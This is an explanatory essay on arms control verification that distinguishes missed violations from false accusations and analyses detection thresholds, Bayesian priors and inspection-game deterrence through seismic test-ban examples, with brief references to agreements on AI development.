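# Missed Violations and False Accusations: The Two Errors of Arms Control Verification and Their Application to Military AI

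## What are the two ways verification can go wrong?

Arms control limits weapons by agreement between states that may one day fight each other. An agreement can cap the number of weapons, ban a whole type, or restrict testing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a later protocol cut that to one site. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required both to destroy every ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces this history from 1945 to April 2026, by which time the last nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries had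 expired without a replacement.

Rivals accept such limits because an arms race can leave both of them poorer and neither safer, as each side's new weapons offset the other's. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes the incentives for two leading powers to pause development of the most capable AI systems, and much the same reasoning applies to missiles. A country that holds back alone is exposed to the other's progress. If both hold back, both are better off, with lower costs and a lower risk of catastrophe, but each could still gain by advancing in secret while the other keeps its word. Gan assumes these payoffs and does not estimate them from real governments, so the model shows how an agreement could benefit both sides, but not that any particular agreement would.

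Some rivalries may lack that last temptation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes many arms races as trust dilemmas, in which neither side has a reason to break an agreement if the other would see the breach and respond in kind. Whether a rival wants to cheat or only fears being the only one to hold back, the agreement depends on what each state can find out about the other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) treats quick and reliable detection of defectors as a condition for an enforceable agreement.

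### Monitoring, verification and response

Finding out takes several steps, and people often run them together under the one word "verification".

Monitoring is the collection of evidence. States photograph each other's bases from satellites, track missile tests by radar and intercept communications. Treaties call these methods "national technical means". Baker recounts that under the later American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia, each side also reported the number, type and location of all its treaty-limited weapons, and the other side checked those reports with satellites and inspectors.

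Verification, in the narrow sense, means judging from the evidence whether the other party is complying. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* separates gathering data from this judgement, which is "made at the political level". Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, likewise describes the evaluation of evidence as essentially political. Analysts can say what a photograph shows, but often not whether it shows a breach, because the image or the treaty's wording is unclear. Political leaders then have to decide.

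Response is what the government does about its verdict. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) distinguishes arms control from domestic regulation because no outside authority can force a state to comply, so states generally rely on reciprocity. According to *Verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a government may ignore an incident, perhaps to protect an intelligence source, or ask quietly for an explanation. It may also accuse the other state publicly, retaliate, or leave the treaty.

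Woolf counts the response to a violation as the last part of a "verification regime", while SIPRI leaves it out. The narrower definition is more useful for studying mistakes, because it separates what an instrument recorded from what a government concluded. A satellite can miss a launcher under a roof, or a cabinet can refuse to believe a correct analysis. In both cases the state treats a cheater as compliant, but better satellites would help only in the first. A state may also correctly identify a violation and fail to respond, which better evidence or judgement would not prevent. Woolf recalls that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected their government to do nothing even if it detected Soviet violations, because it lacked the military means or political will.

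### The four outcomes

Suppose that a treaty allows each of two states 100 missiles. One of them, the inspected state, either keeps to the limit or exceeds it. The other, the verifying state, does not know which. On the evidence it has, it either accepts its rival as compliant or accuses it of cheating. (In practice each side usually inspects the other, but one direction is enough to see the errors.)

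| What the inspected state did | The verifying state accepts it | The verifying state accuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Complied: it has 100 missiles | Correct acceptance | False accusation |
| Cheated: it has 120 missiles | Missed violation | Correct accusation |

In a missed violation, a party cheats and the verifying state treats it as compliant. For example, suppose a state declares 100 missiles and hides 20 more in a warehouse. Satellites find only the 100 at the declared bases, so the verifying government tells its legislature that the treaty is working.

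A false accusation occurs when the verifying state treats a compliant party as a violator. Suppose a treaty allows 100 missiles and the inspected state has exactly 100, but it moves ten of them between bases. Satellites photograph the first base before the move and the second base after it, so analysts count those ten twice and arrive at 110. The verifying state then wrongly announces a breach.

The count of 110 is a false alarm, which SIPRI defines as an event that starts the same process a violation would but has a harmless source. It becomes a false accusation only when a government acts on it. Before then, someone may catch the mistake, for instance by asking the other side about the ten missiles, a step that SIPRI calls excellent and "all too infrequently used".

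*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) uses these same four combinations to model the decision to accuse mathematically. Each has its own value for the verifying state, so the calculation includes the harm of a false accusation as well as the harm of an unanswered violation. O'Neill complained that specialists kept ignoring false accusations. They spoke of "detecting" a violation or "catching" the other side, as though evidence came back as a yes or a no, and in those terms a monitoring system can fail only by missing a violation.

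On a simple view, missing a violation rewards cheating, while a false accusation starts the arms race the agreement was meant to prevent.

The later sections test that claim, and there is some reason to expect the division to be less clear. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2009) pointed out that a state which wrongly believes a threat has gone is unlikely to look for other ways of reducing it, so a missed violation can harm the deceived state as well as benefit the cheater.

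### Why "false positive" will not do

The claim can be put in statistical terms in two contradictory ways. A test is "positive" when it finds what the tester is looking for, and arms inspectors can be looking for either of two things.

If inspectors are looking for compliance, a positive result clears the inspected state. A false positive then clears a cheater, which rewards defection, while a false negative fails to clear a compliant state, which can trigger an arms race. If inspectors are looking for a violation, as in most technical writing, the labels swap, so a false positive flags a compliant state and a false negative misses a cheater.

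Papers on warhead authentication use both conventions, so a reader who carries the term "false positive" from one paper to another can get the two errors backwards. Warhead authentication means checking that an object a state presents as a nuclear warhead is one, without learning how the state built it. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, describe a device whose only output might be a green light for "specified warhead" and a red one for anything else. They write that the inspected country wants a "positive outcome". They do not say which error is a false positive, but the term would most naturally mean a fake that gets the green light. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), "false positives" are genuine warhead cores that the test wrongly flags because they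 differ slightly in age or in how precisely they were machined.

Nuclear material accounting also follows the violation-seeking convention. *Type I and II Error Associated with Verification and Confirmation Measurements* uses the term "false positive of a diversion" for a measurement that suggests someone has removed material when nobody has. The older statistical terms in that title also depend on a convention. A type I error is the rejection of a starting assumption that was true, so its meaning depends on whether the inspector started by assuming honesty or guilt.

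The same kind of false positive can lead to a false accusation under one treaty and a missed violation under another. In writing about weapons that might carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, the Carnegie Endowment uses "false positive" for mistaking a non-nuclear weapon for a nuclear one. Under a regional ban on nuclear weapons, that mistake would lead to a false accusation. At a dismantlement site, where a state earns credit for each warhead it gives up, the same mistake would let the state hand over a dummy and keep the real warhead.

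Some engineers avoid the question of what counts as positive by saying what happened to the object. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), a statistical test that both parties have agreed on beforehand either accepts an item as genuine or rejects it as a hoax. To avoid the same ambiguity, the following sections use "missed violation" and "false accusation", even where a source uses other terms.

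### When the evidence settles nothing

The two-way labels also leave no room for "we cannot tell". Both conventions count an inspection that proves nothing as a negative. The first therefore groups it with findings of guilt, while the second groups it with states that raised no alarm, which makes an inconclusive case look like a finding of compliance.

Verification can also end in unresolved doubt, where the evidence neither confirms compliance nor supports an accusation. In the missile example, the verifying state counts 100 missiles at the declared bases, but the inspected state bars inspectors from a factory hall large enough for 20 more. The inspectors have seen no violation, but they can't rule one out. The refusal may be innocent, since the hall could contain secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty and would help an enemy. *The Manhattan Trap* calls this conflict the transparency-security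 trade-off, in which the access that would prove compliance may also expose a state to attack.

Göttsche and Kirchner give a physical example. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and lead absorbs them. If a detector accurately shows a lot of lead around an object and no sign of plutonium, the object may contain no plutonium, or the lead may be blocking the gamma rays. Göttsche and Kirchner propose that the inspected country, which wants the item to pass, offer another method of measurement or declare the shielding.

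O'Neill uses "ambiguity" to mean a state's uncertainty about whether its partner has complied, which is greatest when compliance and violation seem equally likely. SIPRI describes a case close to that maximum. The SALT II treaty of 1979 forbade changing the throw-weight of an existing missile (roughly, the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent, but the available techniques might have been able to establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. O'Neill also distinguishes not knowing what to believe from not knowing what to do. A government may think a breach only slightly more likely than not and still be quite clear that it should do nothing yet.

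Some disputes are about what the treaty means, even though they look like disputes about the facts. If the treaty does not specify whether a missile in pieces counts towards the 100, the parties will argue even with perfect monitoring, and the table above has no correct row for the case. O'Neill calls this vagueness and distinguishes it from ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what the other side has done.

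Failing to reassure is different from accusing. An accusation is a claim about the other state, and it can be false, while a government that says it cannot tell may be describing its evidence accurately. The accused state can also answer a specific charge, such as that it had ten missiles at a particular base on particular dates, and the parties can take the charge to a joint commission like those set up by American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia. But a compliant state has nothing to rebut when the doubt is about a closed factory hall. Only more access will settle that doubt, and such access may be too risky for the state to grant.

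Woolf lists three objectives for a verification regime: to detect violations, to deter them, and to build confidence in the treaty. A regime can do tolerably well at the first two and still fail at the third. The inspected state then gets no credit for its restraint, and the verifying state, though it has accused nobody, may build a few more missiles in case the other side is hiding some.

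## How does moving the detection threshold trade one error for the other?

Monitoring rarely gives a clear yes or no, so a government has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it counts as a sign of cheating. Nuclear testing is a clear example because the evidence can be a single number. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons (kt), the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each country could estimate the size of the other's tests from the ground shaking recorded by seismometers.

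Those estimates were rough. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, examined an often-quoted accuracy of "a factor of 2". At that accuracy, 95 per cent of the estimates for a 150 kt test would fall between 75 and 300 kt. About half of all estimates for such a test would exceed 150 kt, the legal limit, so an analyst who raised an alarm at every estimate over the limit would flag about half of all legal tests of that size.

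The obvious remedy is to allow a margin, but the one the study suggests looks too small for an instrument this poor. The study compares it to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where the police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but write a ticket above 65. By that standard, it suggests, a reading of 180 to 190 kt would show that a violation had likely taken place. Yet by the study's own figures, half of the readings of a 150 kt test fall between 118 and 191 kt, and a quarter are above 191 kt.

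Raising the threshold would reduce false accusations but miss more illegal tests. For simplicity, the rates below assume that a test is either legal at 150 kt or illegal at 300 kt, and that measurement errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The right-hand columns use a factor of 1.5, which most seismologists thought newer methods could roughly achieve, according to the study.

| Alarm at readings above | False-alarm rate (factor of 2) | Detection probability (factor of 2) | False-alarm rate (factor of 1.5) | Detection probability (factor of 1.5) |
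|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 50% | 98% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 185 kt | 28% | 91% | 16% | 99% |
| 225 kt | 13% | 79% | 2.5% | 92% |
| 300 kt | 2.5% | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% |

### The identification curve

Each threshold corresponds to a point on a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection probability on the vertical axis. O'Neill calls the curve through these points the identification curve, a term he takes from seismology. Engineers and doctors call it the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In O'Neill's model, a government accuses whenever the evidence passes its threshold, so every false alarm becomes a false accusation.

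All such curves share their end points. A government that never accuses is at the bottom left corner, with no false alarms and no detections. One that always accuses is at the top right, because it catches every violator but also flags every compliant party. The straight diagonal between these corners represents a test that is no better than accusing at random. Any test that carries information lies above the diagonal, because it is more likely to raise an alarm when there is cheating than when there is none.

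As the seismometer's threshold falls from a very high level, the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. With the factor-of-2 instrument, the illegal test is about seven times as likely as the legal one to produce a reading of 300 kt. Lowering the threshold slightly at that level therefore adds about seven percentage points of detection for each point of false alarms. At about 212 kt, both tests are equally likely to produce the reading, so detection and false alarms rise by the same amount. By 150 kt, each further point of detection comes with about seven points of false alarms.

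The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the chance of seeing exactly this evidence if the other side cheated, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other side complied. It equals the slope of the curve at the threshold that this evidence just meets. The slope falls from left to right because a government moving in that direction accepts weaker and weaker evidence.

Moving the threshold can never improve both error rates at once, but a better system can. Its curve lies above and to the left of the old one. O'Neill defines a better system as one that, for any policy a government followed with the old system, offers a policy with both a higher detection probability and a lower false-alarm rate. A perfect system's curve would run straight up the left side and then across the top. In the table, reducing the factor from 2 to 1.5 at a threshold of 225 kt raises detection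 from 79 to 92 per cent and cuts false alarms from 13 to 2.5 per cent.

Combining measurements is one way to get the better curve. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that two independent methods, each accurate to a factor of 2, together give a factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. But combining methods reduces only random errors. If every method reads 20 per cent too high, perhaps because the rock at the test site carries seismic waves unusually well, averaging them does not remove the error. A threshold of 225 kt is then equivalent to one of about 188 kt on a correctly calibrated instrument, and the false-alarm rate doubles to 26 per cent although nobody has chosen a stricter policy.

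Two curves may also cross, and then neither system is better for everyone. O'Neill calls a system "sluggish" if it needs a lot of evidence to set off an alarm but its alarms are highly credible. His example is a seismic network backed by a right to drill for radioactivity wherever the seismometers indicate an explosion. Drilling would remove nearly all the false alarms, though the network would still miss some tests. A government cautious about making accusations would value that more than a government inclined to accuse on thin evidence would. The second government would do better with what O'Neill calls a "hair-trigger" system.

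Real curves are harder to draw than these. Seismologists can build one from recorded earthquakes and explosions, but O'Neill points out that nobody was trying to hide those explosions, so the curve may overstate how well the system performs. For limits on missiles, much of the evidence is human judgement, and he thinks the curves may be more useful there for thinking clearly than for making decisions.

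### Why a detection probability alone says little

American officials described their monitoring with one number, the chance of detecting a violation, instead of a curve. In 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to senators how the intelligence agencies rated their ability to verify SALT II, the proposed treaty on long-range missiles and bombers. O'Neill reports that a 90 to 100 per cent chance counted as "high confidence". Lower ratings included "low" for 10 to 50 per cent and "very low" for anything under 10.

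The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) used similar words. It found that the United States could monitor most of the treaty's numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence under existing Soviet practices, and some other provisions only with low confidence. According to a footnote, these confidence terms refer to monitoring uncertainties, including probabilities of detection, and do not indicate military significance. The published findings give no false-alarm rate for any provision.

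The detection ratings are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. O'Neill observes that a government could score perfectly on detection by declaring a violation however weak the evidence, though the treaty would then collapse. Lowering the threshold by a smaller amount also improves the rating, and is easier to overlook. With a threshold of 225 kt, the factor-of-2 seismometer detects 79 per cent of the 300 kt tests, too few for Brown's top rating of "high". Lowering the threshold to 185 kt raises detection to 91 per cent, enough for a "high", but more than doubles the false-alarm rate.

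The chance of detection also depends on the size of the violation. At the 225 kt threshold, the chance of detecting a 200 kt test is only about 37 per cent, so a claim of 79 per cent detection means little unless the speaker gives the size of the violation.

Medicine had the same difficulty with single scores. In *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, Metz (1979) argued for using the full ROC curve because "accuracy" is a limited measure of diagnostic tests. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide when what is being detected is rare. If 2 per cent of parties cheat, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 98 per cent of the time.

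### What an alarm implies

A government that has just received an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the other side cheated. That probability depends on the monitoring system's curve and on the prior, which is the government's estimate of the chance of cheating before it saw the evidence.

If a system has a 90 per cent detection probability and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and the prior probability of cheating is 2 per cent, then 1,000 cases would include 20 cheating parties and 980 compliant ones. The system would raise alarms for 18 of the cheaters and 49 of the compliant parties. Only 18 of the 67 alarms would be correct, so an alarm raises the probability of cheating from 2 per cent to about 27 per cent, and the accused party is still probably innocent.

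The calculation is shorter in odds, which compare the chance of cheating with the chance of compliance:

odds of cheating after the evidence = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Here the prior odds of cheating are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. An alarm is 18 times as likely if the state is cheating as if it is complying (90 per cent divided by 5 per cent), so the odds become 18 to 49, a probability of about 27 per cent. An analyst who began with a prior of 20 per cent would reach about 82 per cent after the same alarm. O'Neill stresses that the two analysts can disagree without either being prejudiced or careless, since a prior can rest on real experience of the other state's goals and political culture.

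Treating the result only as an alarm discards information. With the factor-of-2 seismometer and a threshold of 225 kt, an alarm is about six times as likely from the illegal test as from the legal one, but a reading of exactly 225 kt is only 1.4 times as likely. If analysts report the alarm without the reading, political leaders may mistake a borderline result for strong evidence of a violation.

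### When to accuse

Whether a 27 per cent chance of cheating justifies an accusation depends on how bad a false accusation would be compared with a missed violation. Under O'Neill's rule, a government assigns a value to each of the four outcomes and makes the accusation if doing so has a higher expected value than not accusing.

Two differences between those values decide the matter. The net cost of a false accusation is how much worse off the government is if it accuses a compliant party than if it leaves that party alone. The net cost of a missed violation is how much worse off it is if it ignores a cheater than if it accuses one. Accusing is then worthwhile when

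chance of cheating × net cost of a missed violation > chance of compliance × net cost of a false accusation

Dividing both sides by the chance of compliance and by the net cost of a missed violation puts the odds of cheating on the left and a ratio of costs on the right. Substituting the formula for those odds gives the decision rule:

likelihood ratio × prior odds > net cost of a false accusation ÷ net cost of a missed violation

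In the 27 per cent case the left side is 18/49, or about 0.37, so the government should accuse only if a missed violation would harm it at least 2.7 times as much as a false accusation.

The net harm from missing a violation depends on what an accusation would have achieved. If a government could do nothing about a breach, as many American analysts expected in the 1970s and 1980s, the net harm from missing it is close to zero, and no evidence is strong enough to justify an accusation. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a government choosing the threshold for a test-yield monitor. It similarly finds that giving up verification altogether can be strictly the best policy only if a violation does the same damage whether or not the government challenges it.

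Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a test was an illegal 300 kt explosion, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The next table applies the rule to the factor-of-2 seismometer and shows where the government should set the threshold, first if the two errors are equally bad and then if each in turn is twice as bad as the other.

| Net costs | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection probability |
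|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 272 kt | 5% | 61% |
| False accusation costs twice as much | 8 | 309 kt | 2% | 47% |
| Missed violation costs twice as much | 2 | 240 kt | 9% | 73% |

Doubling the harm assigned to both errors would not change the best threshold, since only their ratio matters. Halving the prior odds of a violation has the same effect on the threshold as doubling the harm assigned to a false accusation, so a government that trusts the other side and one that fears a needless crisis may choose the same threshold for different reasons.

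We can also use the rule in reverse, to infer a government's preferences from its threshold. With the same one-in-five prior, an alarm at 185 kt makes sense only for a government that thinks a missed violation is eight or nine times as bad as a false accusation. Someone who proposes that threshold as technical common sense is taking a strong political position, perhaps without noticing.

With better instruments, governments that disagree about how serious each error is would still choose similar thresholds. At an uncertainty factor of 1.5, the three thresholds in the table become 231, 241 and 221 kt, and detection stays between 85 and 93 per cent.

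These figures assume that readings follow a bell curve, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought almost certainly inaccurate for extreme readings. This matters most for high thresholds, which depend on how often a legal test produces a very large reading. The electrical engineers Kanungo and Haralick show how to choose the best threshold from the priors, the gains and a curve relating the two error rates. Their method doesn't assume any particular distribution, but it still requires a reliable error curve.

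### Many sites, many false alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks negligible for one inspection can become a serious problem across a whole treaty. Suppose a state has 100 sites, all compliant, and each has a 1 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent.

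The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated tests. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that if a country conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kt, the factor-of-2 instrument would have a 92 per cent chance of showing at least one at 225 kt or more. Repetition also makes cheating harder to hide. A single 300 kt test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of reading 150 kt or below, and the chance that three such tests in a row would all do so is roughly 1 in 64,000.

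A lone alarm in a large inspection programme may be worth almost nothing as evidence. Return to the 100 sites, and suppose the government gives a 2 per cent chance that its rival is cheating at one of them, with no idea which, and that the monitors would detect cheating there 90 per cent of the time. A round of inspections that produces exactly one alarm is about 37 per cent likely if the rival is cheating and also about 37 per cent likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the government should still put the chance of cheating at 2 per cent. Two alarms would raise it only to about 4 per cent. (An alarm at a site that analysts already suspected would be another matter.)

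To keep the chance of any false alarm across the 100 sites to 5 per cent, inspectors would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 2,000 at each site. They could reach it by raising the threshold, which would miss more real violations, or by checking each alarm with a second method. If that method were independent of the first, with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a positive result would raise the probability of a real violation from the 27 per cent in the earlier example to about 87 per cent. A negative result would lower it to under 4 per cent. Repeating the same measurement would help much less, because whatever caused the first false alarm might cause another.

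### The prior does not stay fixed

All of these calculations treat the prior as fixed, but it can change with the threshold, because the other side knows it is being watched and can adjust to how closely. If a government raises its threshold because it puts the chance of cheating at 2 per cent, it also makes cheating safer, and the chance may then rise above 2 per cent. O'Neill calls ignoring such reactions "myopic thinking".

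In Weissenberger's model, the inspecting government does not know whether its rival would comply regardless or would cheat unless monitoring deterred it. If the second kind of rival is unlikely enough, the fixed-prior rule gives the better threshold. Otherwise, the government does better to set the threshold just low enough that the rival no longer gains by cheating.

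## Why do both errors make cheating more attractive?

How a rival reacts to a threshold depends on what it can expect to gain by cheating, which inspection games help to calculate. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector checking whether another party is keeping to a legal obligation, such as an arms treaty, which that party may have an interest in violating.

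### The rival's calculation

In Weissenberger's inspection game, the inspected state first chooses whether to comply or violate. The inspecting government then reads its monitor and challenges the state with an accusation if the reading is above the threshold. The inspected state therefore faces four outcomes. In the symbols below, the first letter after the V is the government's response (A for accept, C for challenge) and the second is what the inspected state did (C for complied, V for violated). The values are illustrative.

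| Outcome for the inspected state | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It violates and the government accepts it as compliant | VAV | 10 |
| It complies and the government accepts it as compliant | VAC | 6 |
| It violates and the government accuses it | VCV | 2 |
| It complies and the government accuses it | VCC | 0 |

Cheating without getting caught is the best outcome for this state, which is why the treaty needs verification. The worst outcome is to comply and be accused anyway, because a state that cheats and gets caught at least keeps some of what it gained, perhaps the extra missiles or the data from an illegal test.

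Let x be the chance that a violation leads to an accusation, and y the chance that the government accepts a compliant state as compliant. The missed-violation rate is then 1 − x and the false-accusation rate is 1 − y. The inspected state can expect the following payoffs:

from complying: y × VAC + (1 − y) × VCC

from violating: x × VCV + (1 − x) × VAV

Subtracting the second from the first gives what Weissenberger calls deterrence, D:

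D = (VAV − VCV)x + (VAC − VCC)y − (VAV − VCC)

The state complies when D is positive and violates when it is negative. With the values in the table, D = 8x + 6y − 10.

If the government never makes a false accusation, the state complies as long as the chance of detection is above 50 per cent. That threshold rises to 57.5 per cent if the government falsely accuses 10 per cent of compliant states, and to 72.5 per cent if it falsely accuses 30 per cent. If it falsely accuses more than two-thirds, even perfect detection won't deter cheating, because compliance is then worth less than the payoff of 2 that a caught cheater gets.

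It may be easier to see what is going on if we write the same formula in terms of the errors:

D = 4 − 8 × (missed-violation rate) − 6 × (false-accusation rate)

With perfect monitoring, complying would be worth 4 more than cheating (6 rather than 2). Missed violations reduce this difference by raising the expected value of cheating, and false accusations reduce it by lowering the expected value of complying. False accusations therefore also make cheating more attractive, which the simple view of the two errors leaves out.

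False accusations make cheating more attractive only if they hurt a compliant state. If VAC and VCC were equal, the false-accusation rate would drop out of the formula. The effect doesn't depend on Weissenberger's assumption that the falsely accused state does worst of all. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume the opposite, that a false alarm hurts the inspected state less than getting caught. Their condition for compliance still adds the two error rates, each multiplied by what is at stake for the inspected state.

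Those stakes determine which error weakens deterrence more. Here a missed violation has more weight than a false accusation (8 against 6), because a cheater loses more from an accusation than a compliant state does. A false accusation could have more weight for a state with little to gain from cheating and a lot to lose from an accusation.

### Thresholds that deter

Both x and y depend on the threshold a government sets, so it can't choose them separately. If the seismometer is accurate to a factor of 2 and a rival is choosing between a legal 150 kt test and an illegal 300 kt one, the payoffs above make D positive for thresholds between about 130 and 294 kt. Above that range the monitor misses too many violations, and below it the monitor makes so many false accusations that the rival would rather cheat.

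Deterrence is strongest when the threshold is about 201 kt. A government that sets it lower to look tough will catch a few more illegal tests, if there are any, but it will also make such tests more likely to be worth trying.

Once the rival is complying, the government can gain only by making fewer false accusations, so the strongest deterrent isn't necessarily the best policy. Weissenberger therefore raises the threshold until the rival only just prefers to comply. In this example, that threshold is 294 kt, where the government would detect only 52 per cent of violations but falsely accuse in only 3 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent at 201 kt.

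If the government sets the threshold at 294 kt and has slightly underestimated the rival's temptation to cheat, the rival switches from complying to cheating, and the government's payoff drops sharply. Weissenberger therefore thinks some caution is natural, meaning a threshold a little lower than the calculation recommends.

### Three kinds of partner

The analysis so far assumes that the government knows its rival's payoffs, which real governments don't. In Weissenberger's model, the rival may be one that monitoring can deter, one that would comply regardless, or one that always violates, either because it prefers cheating even when caught or because no available monitor is good enough to deter it. The government assigns a probability to each type and chooses the threshold with the best average result.

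A more tempted rival shows the effect of the mix most clearly. Suppose the deterrable partner values undetected cheating at 20 instead of 10, with its other payoffs unchanged. To deter it, the government has to lower the threshold to 214 kt, where it would falsely accuse a compliant state 16 per cent of the time. Suppose the government's own payoffs are 10 for accepting a compliant state, 7 for falsely accusing one, 3 for accusing a violator and 0 for missing a violation. Each error then lowers its payoff by 3 compared with the correct decision.

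| Deterrable | Always complies | Always violates | Best threshold | Detection probability | False-accusation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 214 kt | 83% | 16% |
| 3% | 97% | 0% | 397 kt | 21% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 197 kt | 88% | 22% |

The first row shows the problem with treating the prior as fixed. If a government put the chance of cheating at one in five and considered the two errors equally bad, the decision rule would give a threshold of 272 kt. The deterrable partner cheats at that threshold, so the estimate of one in five proves correct only because the government acted on it. At 214 kt, neither type of partner cheats.

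In the second row, deterrence isn't worthwhile, because it would mean falsely accusing a compliant state about one time in six to deter a partner that is only 3 per cent likely to exist. The government does better to accept that this partner would cheat, and to accuse only on very strong evidence. The best threshold jumps from 214 to about 360 kt as the probability of a deterrable partner falls below about 5 per cent. Two governments with nearly the same opinion of a rival could therefore have good reasons for very different policies.

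In the third row, there are so many incorrigible violators that catching them matters more than sparing the few partners that comply, so the best threshold is lower than deterrence requires. With enough violators, the best policy approaches accusing every partner regardless of the evidence, which Weissenberger points out is equivalent to having no treaty.

Weissenberger wrote in January 1991, when American opinions of the Soviet Union were changing quickly and some specialists had begun to argue for less verification. Their argument holds in the model if it has become likely enough that the partner always complies. A government can't use the model to determine whether that has happened, and a partner that has been deterred looks the same from outside as one that never wanted to cheat.

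### Why the threat is hard to keep

All of these thresholds depend on the government acting on its alarms. Suppose the monitoring works so well that a deterrable rival complies. Any alarm must then be false, and accusing the rival would only damage a working treaty. The government would therefore rather ignore the alarm, and perhaps stop paying for the monitors. If the rival expects this, it has no reason to keep complying.

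Weissenberger's solution has a commitment problem. The rival is content to comply, but the inspecting government would gain by dropping its threat, and Weissenberger assumes that it must follow through. The solution is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

One possible remedy is for the inspector to announce its procedure in advance and be unable to change it. Avenhaus and Okada call this the inspector-leadership principle and note that various international safeguards systems use it. Under some further assumptions, it leads the inspected party to comply. A safeguards agency with written rules and a permanent staff can plausibly bind itself in this way, but this is harder for a government whose leaders decide each case on its merits.

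O'Neill doubts that governments can commit in advance to when they will make an accusation, unless some mechanism forces them to keep their word. A government bound in this way would sometimes have to make an accusation it didn't believe, even though this would harm its own interests. In O'Neill's model, the government therefore decides whether to accuse only after seeing the evidence.

### Better monitoring, more doubt

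Leaving out the promise leads to some odd results. In O'Neill's model, for example, a better test can leave a government less sure what an alarm means. He was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible.

In his main example, the government considers the two errors equally bad, so it accuses its rival when it thinks cheating is more likely than not. It doesn't know how strongly its rival is tempted to cheat. It has a single test, which returns either "guilty" or "innocent", and it can replace that test with one that makes both errors less often.

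| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the rival cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of an alarm if the rival complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the rival cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that the rival cheated, after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that the rival cheated, after no alarm | 50% | 3% |

An alarm from the improved test is much stronger evidence, because it is 7.6 times as likely from a cheater as from a compliant state, compared with 1.5 times for the original. If the rival still cheated 53 per cent of the time, an alarm would put the chance of guilt at about 90 per cent. But the rival knows about the new test and cheats far less often. The odds of cheating before any evidence are now about 1 to 7.6, which exactly cancels the strength of the alarm, so the chance of guilt after an alarm is only 50 per cent.

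So a government that judged its monitoring by how certain it felt after an alarm would be wrong to prefer the original test. Under the improved test, the rival cheats much less, and the government can be nearly sure of compliance when there is no alarm. Alarms are ambiguous under this test because they have become rare and cheating has become even rarer.

The example also shows how the government's inability to commit weakens deterrence. If the government could commit to making an accusation after every alarm from the improved test, a cheater would face a 76 per cent chance of accusation. With O'Neill's payoffs, that would deter even the most tempted rival. But if no rival cheated, every alarm would be false, and the government would prefer not to act on it. In equilibrium it acts on about 62 per cent of alarms, which is low enough that the most tempted rivals cheat.

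In O'Neill's second example, a better test leads to slightly more cheating. The new test raises the chance of an alarm from 44 to 46 per cent if the rival cheats and lowers it from 20 to 10 per cent if the rival complies. Yet the chance of cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent.

This happens because the government changes its behaviour too. With the original test, it sometimes accused the rival even without an alarm, and overall it accused 46.7 per cent of cheaters and 23.8 per cent of compliant states. With the better test, it can be more cautious, and it accuses 46.2 per cent of cheaters and only 10.3 per cent of compliant states. It gives up half a percentage point of detection to cut false accusations by more than half, and the rival takes advantage of the lower detection rate.

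I would not put much weight on this second result as a warning about better tests.

The better test increases cheating because, under O'Neill's payoffs, a compliant state loses nothing when it is falsely accused, so only the detection rate matters to a would-be cheater. If a falsely accused state lost even a tenth of what a caught cheater loses, and the government kept to the same two policies, the drop in false accusations would outweigh the drop in detection, and the better test would reduce cheating.

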